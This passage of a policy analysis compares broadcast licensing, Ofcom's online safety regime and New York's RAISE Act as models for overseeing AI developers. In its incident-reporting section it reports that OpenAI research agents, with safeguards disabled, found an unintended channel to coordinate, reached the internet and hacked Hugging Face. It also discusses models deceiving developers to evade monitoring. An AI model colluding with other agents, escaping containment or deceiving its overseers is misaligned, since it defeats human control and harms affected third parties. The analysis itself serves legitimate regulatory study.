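The FCC says the ABC order had nothing to do with Kimmel. It had been investigating since March 2025 whether Disney discriminated by race or sex in its diversity programmes, and says Disney's answers were incomplete. A long-standing rule lets the agency demand an early application if it considers one essential to an investigation. Its lawyers added that the stations could keep broadcasting throughout. Carr also defended the wider duty, saying broadcasters "struck a deal with the American people" in which they use valuable airwaves for free and must serve the public in return (Noveck (2026), in *FCC chairman defends actions against ABC*, an Associated Press report).

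In a letter to Senate Democrats, Carr (2026) accused them of having done the same thing. He wrote that after they complained about Sinclair, a conservative station owner, the FCC under President Biden left hundreds of the company's routine licence renewals undecided. The FCC also considered a petition against a Fox station over what a separate Fox cable channel had allegedly shown. If he is right, this is a reason to limit the FCC's power over licences, because both parties would have used it.

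The former officials make a strong case that the discrimination inquiry was a pretext. The renewal form does not ask about employment, and the FCC gave ABC its list of deficiencies only after issuing the order. In July, Carr also said the review would consider something unrelated to hiring, ABC's decision not to interrupt its evening programmes for a presidential address, according to The Desk's *FCC Chairman Carr* (2026). TechFreedom's *TF Opposition to Petitions to Deny ABC Renewal* (2026) argues that the FCC should bring an ordinary enforcement case if it has evidence of discrimination, and that the public interest standard is too vague to justify taking a licence away.

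There is some precedent for punishing slanted news. Daniel Suhr, in *Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check*, argues that stations have lost licences for deliberately skewing coverage towards favoured candidates. But he also cites a study of news distortion complaints from 1969 to 1999 that found two short-term renewals, both for stations that had also broken many other rules. This suggests that the FCC acted on distortion mainly when stations had committed other misconduct.

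On 25 November 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the early review while ABC's lawsuit continues. She found ABC was likely to prove retaliation, and wrote that "this is not a close case" (AP's *Judge blocks FCC review of ABC station licenses for now* (2026)). The proceedings alone were enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness" because the stations could lose their licences, according to Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026). The judge refused a broader order against any future threats, formal or informal, because ABC had not said what those might be. The FCC says she was wrong and that it expects to win.

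ABC had the money to sue and a written FCC order to challenge. A smaller station that quietly dropped a programme after a phone call would have had much less evidence to show a judge.

### Pressure through insurers

A financial regulator can influence speech without power over the speaker. *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises insurers and banks. Her department was investigating insurance policies sold under the name of the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group. Some of the policies illegally covered losses from intentional shootings.

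After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida school in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. According to the NRA, she told them she would overlook unrelated breaches if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She then published letters urging insurers and banks to consider the "reputational risks" of such customers. Several insurers stopped doing business with the NRA.

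The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. Vullo could criticise the NRA and punish real breaches of insurance law, but she could not use her power over insurers to punish or suppress the NRA's speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, the Court considered the official's tone, her power over the listener, whether the listener took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned harmful consequences.

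The NRA won on the principle but got no damages, because an appeals court held in 2025 that Vullo was immune, since the law had not been clear enough in 2018. The same year, American bank regulators stopped examining banks for reputational risk, partly because critics said it let examiners push banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers.

Vullo's alleged offer took place in a private meeting and depended on her discretion over which breaches to pursue. Private meetings and discretion are normal in supervision and part of what makes it useful, so the case is awkward for people who support supervision.

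### A public interest standard for AI

The scarcity argument does not apply to AI developers. Advanced chips and electricity are scarce only in the ordinary sense that Coase described. One company's model does not stop another's from working, and the government does not have to choose who may train a model.

In *User Data as Public Resource* (2019), the media scholar Philip Napoli proposed another basis for public interest duties. He argued that the combined data of millions of users is a public resource, much like the airwaves, and that social media companies should therefore accept such duties. A similar argument might apply to AI models trained on what the public has written, but the comparison with a frequency is weak because training on a text does not use it up or exclude anyone else from it. Senator Michael Bennet's Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 would have created an agency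 to regulate large platforms, including some that offer AI-generated content, under the old broadcasting standard of "public interest, convenience, and necessity".

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who opposes licensing AI developers, has argued since the 1990s that the public interest standard has no fixed meaning and changes to suit whoever is in power. The ABC dispute supports his argument. Officials already take an interest in models' output. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met tests of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". A developer can refuse that business and sell to other customers, but it would not have that option if the same officials decided whether to renew its licence.

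Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects a model's output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that it generally does, largely because users have a right to receive information and to use AI to create their own speech. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that it does not, because a model can produce almost anything, so its answers do not express what its developer means to say. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

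Legislators can act before that question is answered if most of the duties they impose don't concern model output. A rule that a company must protect its model weights, limit what its agents can access or report a break-in governs conduct. Legislators have never needed a scarcity argument to impose duties of this kind on banks. A rule against giving users instructions for making a pathogen concerns content, so it would have to be narrow and clearly linked to serious physical harm. A duty to make models fair, balanced or good for democracy would repeat the problem seen in broadcasting, even if well intended.

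Even under a narrow statute, an agency could still use investigations to apply pressure. After Media Matters, a liberal watchdog, reported that advertisements on Elon Musk's platform X appeared beside antisemitic posts, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from the group. A lower court blocked the demand after Media Matters called it retaliation (D.C. Circuit, 2025). AI examiners would request documents routinely, so they should have to record which safety duty each request concerns. They should also have to record any conversation with a developer about its models' political or cultural answers, and an inspector outside the agency should be able to read those records.

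### Candour and public participation

The duty of candour is the part of broadcast law best suited to overseeing AI developers. The FCC can decide whether a company has lied to it without judging what makes good programming. In the RKO case, the court accepted lack of candour as a ground for the FCC's decision and rejected the others. The FCC also took WXUR, a Pennsylvania station, off the air in the early 1970s, largely over the fairness doctrine. The appeals judges disagreed with each other about fairness, but upheld the decision because the station had misled the agency about its planned programmes.

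For an AI developer, candour would mean disclosing a failed safety test or a stolen copy of a model without being asked. The penalties should start well below closure, because the history of broadcasting suggests that regulators rarely use a penalty that would destroy a company. The Constitution also limits what the government can make companies disclose. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. It held that the law probably compelled them to speak on controversial subjects. A requirement to give a regulator factual reports about security and testing should be easier to defend.

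Public participation could work much as it did after the WLBT case, though AI companies have no local service area to define who may take part. A statute could let outside researchers, employees and people harmed by a model submit evidence that a developer has broken a safety duty. The developer would have to answer in writing, and the regulator would hold a hearing only if an important fact remained in dispute.

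Participation would need protection from abuse, because challengers in the 1970s found that a petition could extract concessions whatever its merits. Companies can also mobilise the public. ABC's stations broadcast advertisements urging viewers to defend their licences, and most of the more than 150,000 short comments that the FCC received supported renewal. Law360's *ABC Viewers Seek License Denials If Disney Cuts FCC Deal* reports that some viewers and media groups asked the FCC to deny renewal if Disney made a deal with the agency to keep its licences. A regulator should therefore weigh evidence rather than count comments, and should publish any settlement. The statute should also bar petitions based on a model's political slant, since two of the petitions against ABC asked the FCC to punish the stations for alleged bias.

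## Ofcom, from broadcast licences to safety duties for online services

Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, licenses television and radio stations as the FCC does, but it also openly judges their programmes. It revoked the licence of the Chinese news channel CGTN in 2021 and those of the Russian channel RT in 2022. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom also oversees social media, search engines and pornography sites, none of which needs a licence. Its record therefore lets us compare regulating companies with and without the power to decide who may operate.

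### Licences, programmes and sanctions

A company that provides a television service under British jurisdiction without a licence commits a crime. According to Ofcom's *Notice of revocation of Licence Number TLCS000575*, the licence must belong to whoever has general control over which programmes the channel shows. Bodies with mainly political aims and companies they control cannot hold a licence, and Ofcom has no discretion to make exceptions.

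The licensee must also be a "fit and proper person", and Ofcom must revoke the licence if it no longer believes the licensee is one. Ofcom's *Notice of a Decision under Section 3(3) of the Broadcasting Act 1990*, issued to RT's owner, sets out how Ofcom applies the test. The main question is whether Ofcom can expect the company to be a responsible broadcaster. Ofcom looks at how well the company has followed the rules, and at its conduct outside broadcasting if that could affect its future behaviour or public confidence in licensing. Ofcom sets a high threshold for finding a company unfit because the company would then have to stop broadcasting altogether.

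Every licensee must follow the Broadcasting Code. Ofcom's *Section five* (2021), which covers news and politics, requires news to be accurate and show "due impartiality". "Due" means appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so a channel need not give every view equal time. A presenter may argue for one side of a political question if the programme or series adequately represents the others. On major controversies, a suitably wide range of significant views must appear in each programme or in a clearly linked and timely one.

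American courts justified broadcast regulation by the scarcity of frequencies. In 2020, a British court hearing RT's challenge to Ofcom's rulings against it instead cited the "immediacy and impact" of broadcasting. This reason also applies to satellite and cable channels, for which scarcity is a poor argument.

Ofcom's *Procedures for the consideration of statutory sanctions in breaches of broadcast licences* (2017) lists the penalties for serious, deliberate, repeated or reckless breaches. Ofcom can order a channel not to repeat a programme, or to broadcast a correction. It can fine most commercial broadcasters up to £250,000 or 5% of their qualifying revenue, whichever is greater. It can revoke most licences, and shorten or suspend some. Officials who investigated the breach cannot choose the penalty. The broadcaster normally has 15 working days to respond in writing, and can ask for a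 private hearing.

Ofcom's rulings on single programmes can build up into a record against a company. The law firm Wiggin describes a case in which the news channel GB News defended a one-sided political programme by saying it hoped to follow it with one featuring Keir Starmer. Starmer had not confirmed, and Ofcom replied that a channel cannot rely on a guest it only hopes to book. Ofcom treated the breach as a repeat because it had found similar breaches in two other GB News programmes within the previous 11 months.

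### CGTN and the question of control

Star China Media held CGTN's British licence. Ofcom had relied on information the company supplied in 2011. In 2019 Ofcom asked who was responsible for running the channel, and the company's British contact replied that Star China Media was still the licensee. In February 2020 the campaign group Safeguard Defenders sent Ofcom evidence about the company's ownership and asked whether the Chinese Communist Party ultimately controlled it.

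Ofcom demanded information from the companies involved and found that Star China Media only distributed the channel, while CGTN Corporation decided what it showed. Both companies accepted this, and CGTN Corporation applied to take over the licence. Ofcom twice gave it more time to apply, but the corporation left some of Ofcom's questions unanswered, and its application depended on a reorganisation that it never completed. The corporation also belonged to China Central Television, a state broadcaster with ties to the Communist Party, so the ban on political bodies disqualified it. Ofcom revoked the licence on 4 February 2021.

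Ofcom was also dealing with complaints about what CGTN had shown. Joshi (2021), writing for Hong Kong Free Press, describes programmes with footage of a man who appeared to confess to a crime. Ofcom could revoke the licence without ruling on those programmes. It only had to establish who chose them, a factual question that a regulator can settle from company documents.

A similar rule could help with AI models that one company trains and another sells. The regulator would determine which company can change, restrict or withdraw the model and place the duties on that company. But how well the rule works depends on the regulator's checks, and in CGTN's case Ofcom began a proper investigation only after an outside group complained.

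### RT and the prediction of future conduct

Ofcom had to predict how the channel RT would behave. It recorded 15 breaches against RT's owner, TV Novosti, between 2012 and 2017, most of them concerning accuracy or impartiality. Officials met RT's staff several times to explain the rules. In 2018 Ofcom found seven more breaches of the impartiality rules, in programmes on subjects such as the war in Syria and the poisoning of Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, and fined the company £200,000. RT then went almost four years without another breach.

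After Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Ofcom opened 29 investigations into programmes that RT had shown over four days. On 8 March it told TV Novosti, which held RT's licences, that it was likely to revoke them, and gave it two days to reply. TV Novosti pointed to its clean record and asked for more time. Ofcom extended the deadline to 15 March, which the company said was still too soon, especially without British lawyers. Ofcom revoked all three licences on 18 March.

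Ofcom had not yet finished any of the 29 investigations. It relied instead on RT's past record, its funding by the Russian state, and a new Russian law under which journalists could be jailed for up to 15 years for reports about the army that the state considered false. Ofcom concluded that RT could not obey both this law and the British rules on impartiality. It did not treat state funding as enough by itself, because doing so could exclude many foreign channels and leave viewers with fewer points of view.

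The prediction was probably right, since Ofcom later found that all 29 programmes had broken the impartiality rules, although it was judging its own earlier concerns. A regulator that could act only on finished cases would have had to let the channel keep broadcasting until then.

The hurried procedure is harder to defend. RT was already off British television because of European Union sanctions, so taking a few more weeks to decide would have done little harm, though Ofcom feared the channel might return at any time. RT called the regulator "a tool of the government", according to the BBC's *Russia Today*. Ofcom published detailed reasons that a court could examine, but a test as broad as "fit and proper" could be abused, like the American public interest standard, by a regulator with less independence or a weaker case.

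Revoking the licences also did little to keep RT off the internet. When Ofcom made its decision, RT's documentary channel was still streaming online, and some of its other channels were intermittently available.

### A duty of care instead of a licence

Licensing every website where people can post would be impractical, and it would give officials a say in who may publish. Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, and Will Perrin, a former civil servant who helped create Ofcom, proposed an alternative in a series of papers for the Carnegie UK Trust from 2018. They compared social media platforms to public places such as bars and theme parks. British law imposes some safety duties that don't depend on a licence. People who run such places have long had to take reasonable care of visitors, and since 1974 employers have had to protect people from risks at work.

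Woods and Perrin proposed that platforms should have a statutory duty of care towards their users. In an ordinary negligence case, an injured person sues after the harm and has to prove that the company caused it. Under their plan, a regulator would enforce the duty before anyone was hurt, by checking whether the company had identified and reduced the dangers in its service. The regulator would judge the design of the service and leave decisions about individual posts to the company.

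The government adopted the idea in a 2019 white paper. *Five things you need to know about the Online Safety Act*, by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the law, traces the Act's origins to a 2013 speech by David Cameron about protecting children. Parliament passed the Act in October 2023. By then the single duty of care had become many duties. Carnegie UK's *Revised Online Safety Bill* (2021), an alternative draft, had tried to keep the duties focused on safer systems and processes.

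### From risk assessment to court order

The Online Safety Act 2023 mainly covers search engines and "user-to-user" services, where people can come across what other users post. It covers foreign services that have enough links to the United Kingdom, such as a significant number of British users.

The company must first make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risk that people will find illegal content on its service or use the service to commit serious crimes. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also assess the risk of harm to them. It must then take proportionate measures to reduce those risks, remove illegal material quickly once it learns of it, and handle complaints. For example, a platform that lets adults message children might find a high risk of grooming and respond by hiding children's profiles from strangers. The duties on illegal content took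 effect in March 2025, and the duties to protect children in July.

Ofcom's codes of practice recommend specific measures for each duty. Under Part 3 of the Act, a company that takes those measures counts as having complied with the duty, a protection lawyers call a safe harbour. A company can take other measures instead, but must record what it did and how this satisfies the law. Either way, it must keep written records of its risk assessments.

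Ofcom can demand information from any company it regulates. Meta, X and TikTok challenged its requests for data on how they moderate content, but a court ruled that they had not shown the burden to be disproportionate, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Ofcom can also have an outside expert examine and report on a company, at the company's expense. Parliament borrowed this power from British financial regulation.

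Like FINRA's members, companies with worldwide revenue above a threshold pay compulsory fees, which cover the cost of Ofcom's online safety work. Ofcom's staff deal continuously with the largest and riskiest services, which makes this part of its work closer to bank supervision. X, for instance, now reports every quarter on how it handles users' complaints about suspected hate and terrorist content. According to Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation*, the first report, in October 2026, showed that X was reviewing this content faster, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X removed illegal material.

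If Ofcom thinks a company has broken the law, it sends the company a provisional decision with its evidence, considers the reply, and then makes a final decision. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it in Britain.

| | Broadcasting | Online services |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Ofcom licence | None needed |
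| What Ofcom judges | The licensee's fitness and its programmes | The company's risk assessments and safety systems |
| Maximum fine | Usually £250,000 or 5% of qualifying revenue, whichever is greater | £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
| How to stop the service | Ofcom revokes the licence | A court orders other companies to block it or stop dealing with it |

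Managers can also be prosecuted, though less easily than many people think. *5 Online Safety Act common misconceptions*, by the law firm RPC, explains that a manager can be liable if Ofcom names him or her in a demand for information and the company does not comply. For failures to protect children from harmful content, Ofcom must first investigate and order the company to take particular steps. The company must then fail to take them without a reasonable excuse, and the manager must have consented to this, connived in it or been negligent. Lewis Silkin's *The Online Safety Bill* describes similar liability over notices about child sexual abuse. British bank managers, by contrast, mostly face fines and bans.

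### Enforcement on age checks

Ofcom began with pornography sites, opening an enforcement programme on age checks in January 2025. In December 2025 it fined one provider, AVS Group, £1 million for inadequate checks. On 4 September 2026 it fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for ignoring a demand for information. That provider's site has since introduced age checks. Later in September, Ofcom opened an investigation of Aylo, the company behind Pornhub.

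The £700,000 fine seems to have achieved its purpose, although it is less than 4% of the £18 million that Ofcom can impose on even a small company. Age checks are among the easiest duties to enforce, because an investigator can visit a site and see whether it asks for proof of age. Judging whether a large platform has done enough about illegal images is much harder, as Ofcom's investigation of X shows.

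### Grok and the gap for chatbots

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's platform X, to make sexualised images of real people, and reports suggested that some showed children. Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. X replied in time, and on 12 January Ofcom opened a formal investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks from illegal images and pornography.

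The law firm CMS wrote in *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes* that Ofcom expected a provisional decision to take a few months. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), investigators found that some pornography behind X's age gate was visible to accounts whose users had not proved they were adults. The problem was not directly related to Grok, and X fixed it immediately. On 14 October Ofcom set aside the questions about children's exposure to pornography, without ruling on them, to concentrate on illegal content. In early December the case was still open, and Ofcom had not announced a provisional decision.

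Ofcom's powers also covered only part of the problem. It could investigate whether X had controlled the spread of illegal images on its platform, but it said in February that the Act did not let it investigate xAI, which develops Grok, over images made with a standalone chatbot (MLex's *UK online safety probe into X's Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI* (2026)).

The Act covers a chatbot that searches the live internet or lets users share its output with each other. But a chatbot that only generates its own answers for one user at a time may escape the duties on illegal content, even if it is just as dangerous. The Act also requires age checks on services that provide pornography. Ofcom has used that rule to investigate Novi, which runs a companion chatbot, according to GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety*.

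The Crime and Policing Act 2026 gave ministers the power to close this gap. On 8 December the government began consulting on how to use that power, and proposed a new category of AI services under Ofcom, as Reuters reported in *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026). Providers would have to assess the risk that their systems produce illegal content, such as child abuse images or encouragement to commit suicide, and take steps to reduce it. According to the DCMS press release *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the consultation also covers image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. It closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year, so the gap remains almost a year after the scandal.

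### Free speech, checklists and delay

Big Brother Watch objects that a law meant to protect children now regulates what everyone says online. Its main worry is that platforms will delete lawful posts to avoid liability. Ofcom's answer, quoted in Advanced Television's *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, is that it "is not a censor" and does not tell platforms which posts or accounts to remove.

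Ofcom's answer deals with direct censorship but not with the incentive to be overcautious. A platform risks a very large fine if it leaves illegal material online, but usually risks little if it deletes lawful material. The Act requires platforms to consider freedom of expression, and Ofcom's codes include safeguards for it. But platforms might still be overcautious, as American broadcasters said they were under the fairness doctrine.

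Critics also complain that the codes encourage box-ticking. Adopting the recommended measures protects a company legally, so it has little reason to do more, even if its own assessment shows a remaining danger. Tarullo's criticism of checklists in American bank supervision applies here too.

Ofcom has responded by strengthening its codes. In September 2026 it warned companies that they had only weeks left to adopt measures against illegal intimate images and deepfakes. In November it announced tougher rules on child sexual abuse material (Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026)), partly because AI had made such material more common. These changes improve the codes, but they came many months after the Grok scandal, and a company that only follows the codes will always be behind the newest methods of abuse.

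Ofcom defends the delay by saying the law obliges it to give companies a full opportunity to respond before it decides. This is fair, and a rushed decision against X might not be upheld in court. But that duty does not explain why Ofcom spent nine months on a wide investigation before narrowing it. A supervisor working as bank supervisors do could have asked for interim limits on the image tool while the investigation continued.

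Foreign companies can also refuse to cooperate. In October 2025 Ofcom fined the American message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering its demands for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court, arguing that the regulator was trying to restrict speech that the US Constitution protects. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom explained in July 2026 how it can pursue unpaid fines from companies with and without assets in Britain, and pointed out that courts can order internet providers to block a site. Blocking would probably worry a company that wants British customers, but people can often get round it, and it doesn't stop them from using a model they have already downloaded.

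### Who could write the codes for AI

The law could give frontier developers a similar duty to assess and reduce the risks from their models, without requiring them to hold a licence. A draft bill in the US Senate also relies on a duty of care. Because a developer would have no licence to renew, it would have less reason than an American broadcaster to please officials over political content, though an investigation could still put pressure on it.

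The British duties would have to cover more than they do now. They concern illegal material that people find or create through a service, and the December proposal would apply the same approach to more chatbots. A developer could meet all these duties even if its own staff used a dangerous model without limits or someone stole the model's weights.

The codes would be harder to write. Ofcom could set a standard for age checks because companies already sold several kinds, and testers could measure how often each one failed. Platforms also had a proven way to find known abuse images, by comparing uploads with a database. A code on protecting model weights could similarly borrow from ordinary computer security. But nobody can reliably show that a model will not deceive its testers, so a code on deception could recommend little more than the tests developers already run. With a safe harbour, a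 developer that ran those tests would comply with the law even if its own researchers considered them inadequate.

Legislators could limit the safe harbour to risks for which regulators can recommend measures that work. For other risks, the developer would have to choose its own measures, explain them in writing and defend them to the regulator, as a British platform must if it departs from the codes. The regulator would then need staff who could judge these explanations. Ofcom could get help from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Without such expertise, it would struggle to justify fining a developer 10% of its revenue for failing to take a measure that no one had been able to specify.

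## AI developers under New York law, EU law and the bills before Congress

New York has assigned oversight of frontier developers to its financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, which was also at issue in the NRA case. From 1 January 2027, an office in the department will register the largest AI developers and collect their safety reports. The European Commission can already do more than this, since it has been able to inspect general-purpose models and fine the companies that supply them since August 2026. In December it was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. Members of Congress have proposed several federal laws, some of which would override state rules like New York's.

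### How New York's law took shape

Two state legislators, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The version passed by the legislature in June 2025 prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators had agreed to amend it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

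Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced the original text with one modelled on California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which has been in force since January 2026. They also removed the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum penalty for a repeated violation from $30 million to $3 million. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes both states' approach as "trust but verify". Developers publicly explain how they manage the worst risks and report serious incidents to state officials.

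New York also copied California's thresholds. A company is a frontier developer if it uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, including any later fine-tuning, and a large one if its annual revenues also exceed $500 million. The Act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it can apply to a Californian company with no offices in the state. It exempts academic research at the state's universities.

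### What developers must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that covers catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

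The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, lists ten subjects the framework must describe in detail. The developer must explain how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights. It must also explain how it manages the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model will evade the people and systems monitoring it.

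A developer that does not follow its own framework breaks the law, but the Act sets no standard for how good the framework has to be. If one company promises ten kinds of safety test before each release and runs eight, while another promises two and runs both, only the first has broken the law. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to keep the promises few and vague. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can tell a firm that its controls are inadequate.

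The developer must review its framework every year and, within 30 days of making an important change, publish the new version with a justification. If the Act had been in force in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause, the company would have had to explain the change but would not have needed anyone's permission.

All frontier developers must publish a short report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part. They may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must keep the full text for five years. The Act does not give the new office an express right to read it.

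### What they must report in confidence

Every three months, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer can follow a different reasonable schedule if it proposes one and the office agrees. These summaries are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, for much the same reason that bank ratings are secret. This requirement is the most original part of the state laws because it covers models the public may not yet have heard of.

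In New York, a frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of deciding that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe so. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California allows 15 days for an ordinary report. New York's financial regulator has applied the same 72-hour deadline to cybersecurity incidents at banks and insurers since 2017.

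The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury as a result. It also includes actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

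The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents in July 2026 shows how important that last category is. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) reports that most of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and had switched off safeguards that would normally have blocked such activity. It meant to keep the agents apart, but they found an unintended way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and coordinated the attack.

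Nothing suggests that anybody was physically hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion. New York's rules would therefore have required OpenAI to report the attack only if its agents had used "deceptive techniques" against the company and shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and a lawyer could argue either side of that question. If a foreign government stole a company's best model, the company would have no duty to report the theft unless someone was injured. A duty of candour like the PRA's would cover both events.

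### Registration without a licence

New York goes beyond California by requiring large developers to register. According to the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer must have a current disclosure statement and have paid its share of the costs to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement names the company, its offices and three contacts who can answer officials' questions. It expires after two years, or earlier if the model's ownership or other important information changes. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed.

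The statement must also identify owners. A private company lists everyone who has a beneficial interest of 5% or more, or had one in the past five years, including people who hold their shares through someone else. For a company listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 50%. Officials could therefore learn from the filing that a foreign fund owned 8% of a private developer, but not that the same fund owned 30% of a listed one. This gap matters less because securities law already makes large holdings in listed American companies public.

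Unlike a bank regulator, New York's office has no grounds to reject an owner or refuse a complete filing, so registering is more like being listed in a business register than getting a banking licence.

The penalty for not registering is also small. After a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 a day plus any fees the company owes. A company that ignored the duty for a year would pay a penalty of $365,000, less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. The attorney general may have a stronger remedy. A long-standing New York statute lets her ask a court to stop a business from repeatedly breaking the law, and the RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place. But a court might not order a developer to stop running its models just because it failed to register.

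### DIGIT and the attorney general

Hochul announced the office early in 2026 as the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. It was to oversee AI, digital safety and technology more widely (National Law Review, *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda*, 2026). On 21 September she named its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had led compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). By comparison, the New York Fed had roughly 20 people for each of its largest banks in 2014.

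DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in James's office, will lead the unit, which was still hiring.

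DIGIT can impose penalties only over registration and fees. For everything else, James has to sue. She can ask a court for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, does not report an incident, makes a seriously misleading statement about safety or departs from its framework. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risks, but the Act sets no penalty if they don't. Members of the public can report incidents to DIGIT but cannot sue under the Act.

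The companies pay for DIGIT in "pro rata shares", a method New York's financial regulator already uses for banks and insurers. Like FINRA, DIGIT therefore does not have to compete for public money. The Act does not specify how to calculate those shares. Basing them on revenue would charge Google far more than a specialised AI company, even if both needed the same amount of oversight.

### The supervisory powers DIGIT lacks

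A developer might state in its quarterly summary that an internal coding agent poses little risk. A bank examiner who doubted such a statement could check the evidence behind it and send the board a finding.

DIGIT can read the summary the company writes, put questions to the company's contact person and pass the summary to the attorney general. The Act does not give it the power to enter the company's offices, interview staff, demand the underlying test results or test the agent itself, so it must largely trust the company's account. DIGIT also cannot approve or remove the company's executives, cap its growth, or order it to correct a weakness or hold back a model.

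DIGIT could narrow the gap by writing rules. It may consider requiring further reports or publications that promote safety and transparency, including plans for sharing information after an incident. It also decides what information a disclosure statement must contain, so it could ask every developer for a list of its internal models, the date of each one's last safety test and the name of the executive responsible. Developers might sue if the office used these provisions to create a general right of inspection, which legislators did not give it directly.

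Rules could also make individuals at AI companies more accountable. The Department of Financial Services already requires a bank's highest-ranking executive and its security chief to sign a yearly statement on compliance with the department's cybersecurity rules. The RAISE Act only requires developers to have contact people, who receive official questions but are not responsible for anything that goes wrong.

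Employees may be the best source for what a company leaves out of its reports. California's law protects frontier developers' employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Davis Polk points out that the New York Act has no such protection, so employees must rely on the state's general whistleblower law. In September, James's office advertised a portal for technology workers to report dangerous or illegal AI development.

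New York is also gaining some technical expertise, though outside DIGIT. In November, Hochul established a state research centre to study whether AI systems are secure, can be manipulated or could produce dangerous results, according to CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026). Its researchers could help officials judge a developer's summary, but DIGIT would still need a legal right to the evidence behind it.

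### Sharing reports between states

An incident at one developer may matter to every state where people use its models. Narayan suggests that New York share its confidential reports with other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. This would not require new legislation, because the Act lets DIGIT send incident reports and internal risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion.

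States without an AI law would benefit most, because developers don't have to report anything to them. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the state's reports, could learn of an incident up to 12 days before the state's own deadline. Officials could also look for patterns across companies, as the coordinator in Mehta's scheme would.

Reports that DIGIT passes on stay exempt from New York's freedom of information law, but that exemption does not bind other states. A state that wanted to join would have to show that it could keep the reports secret. Otherwise, a description of an unrepaired weakness might reach the people best able to exploit it.

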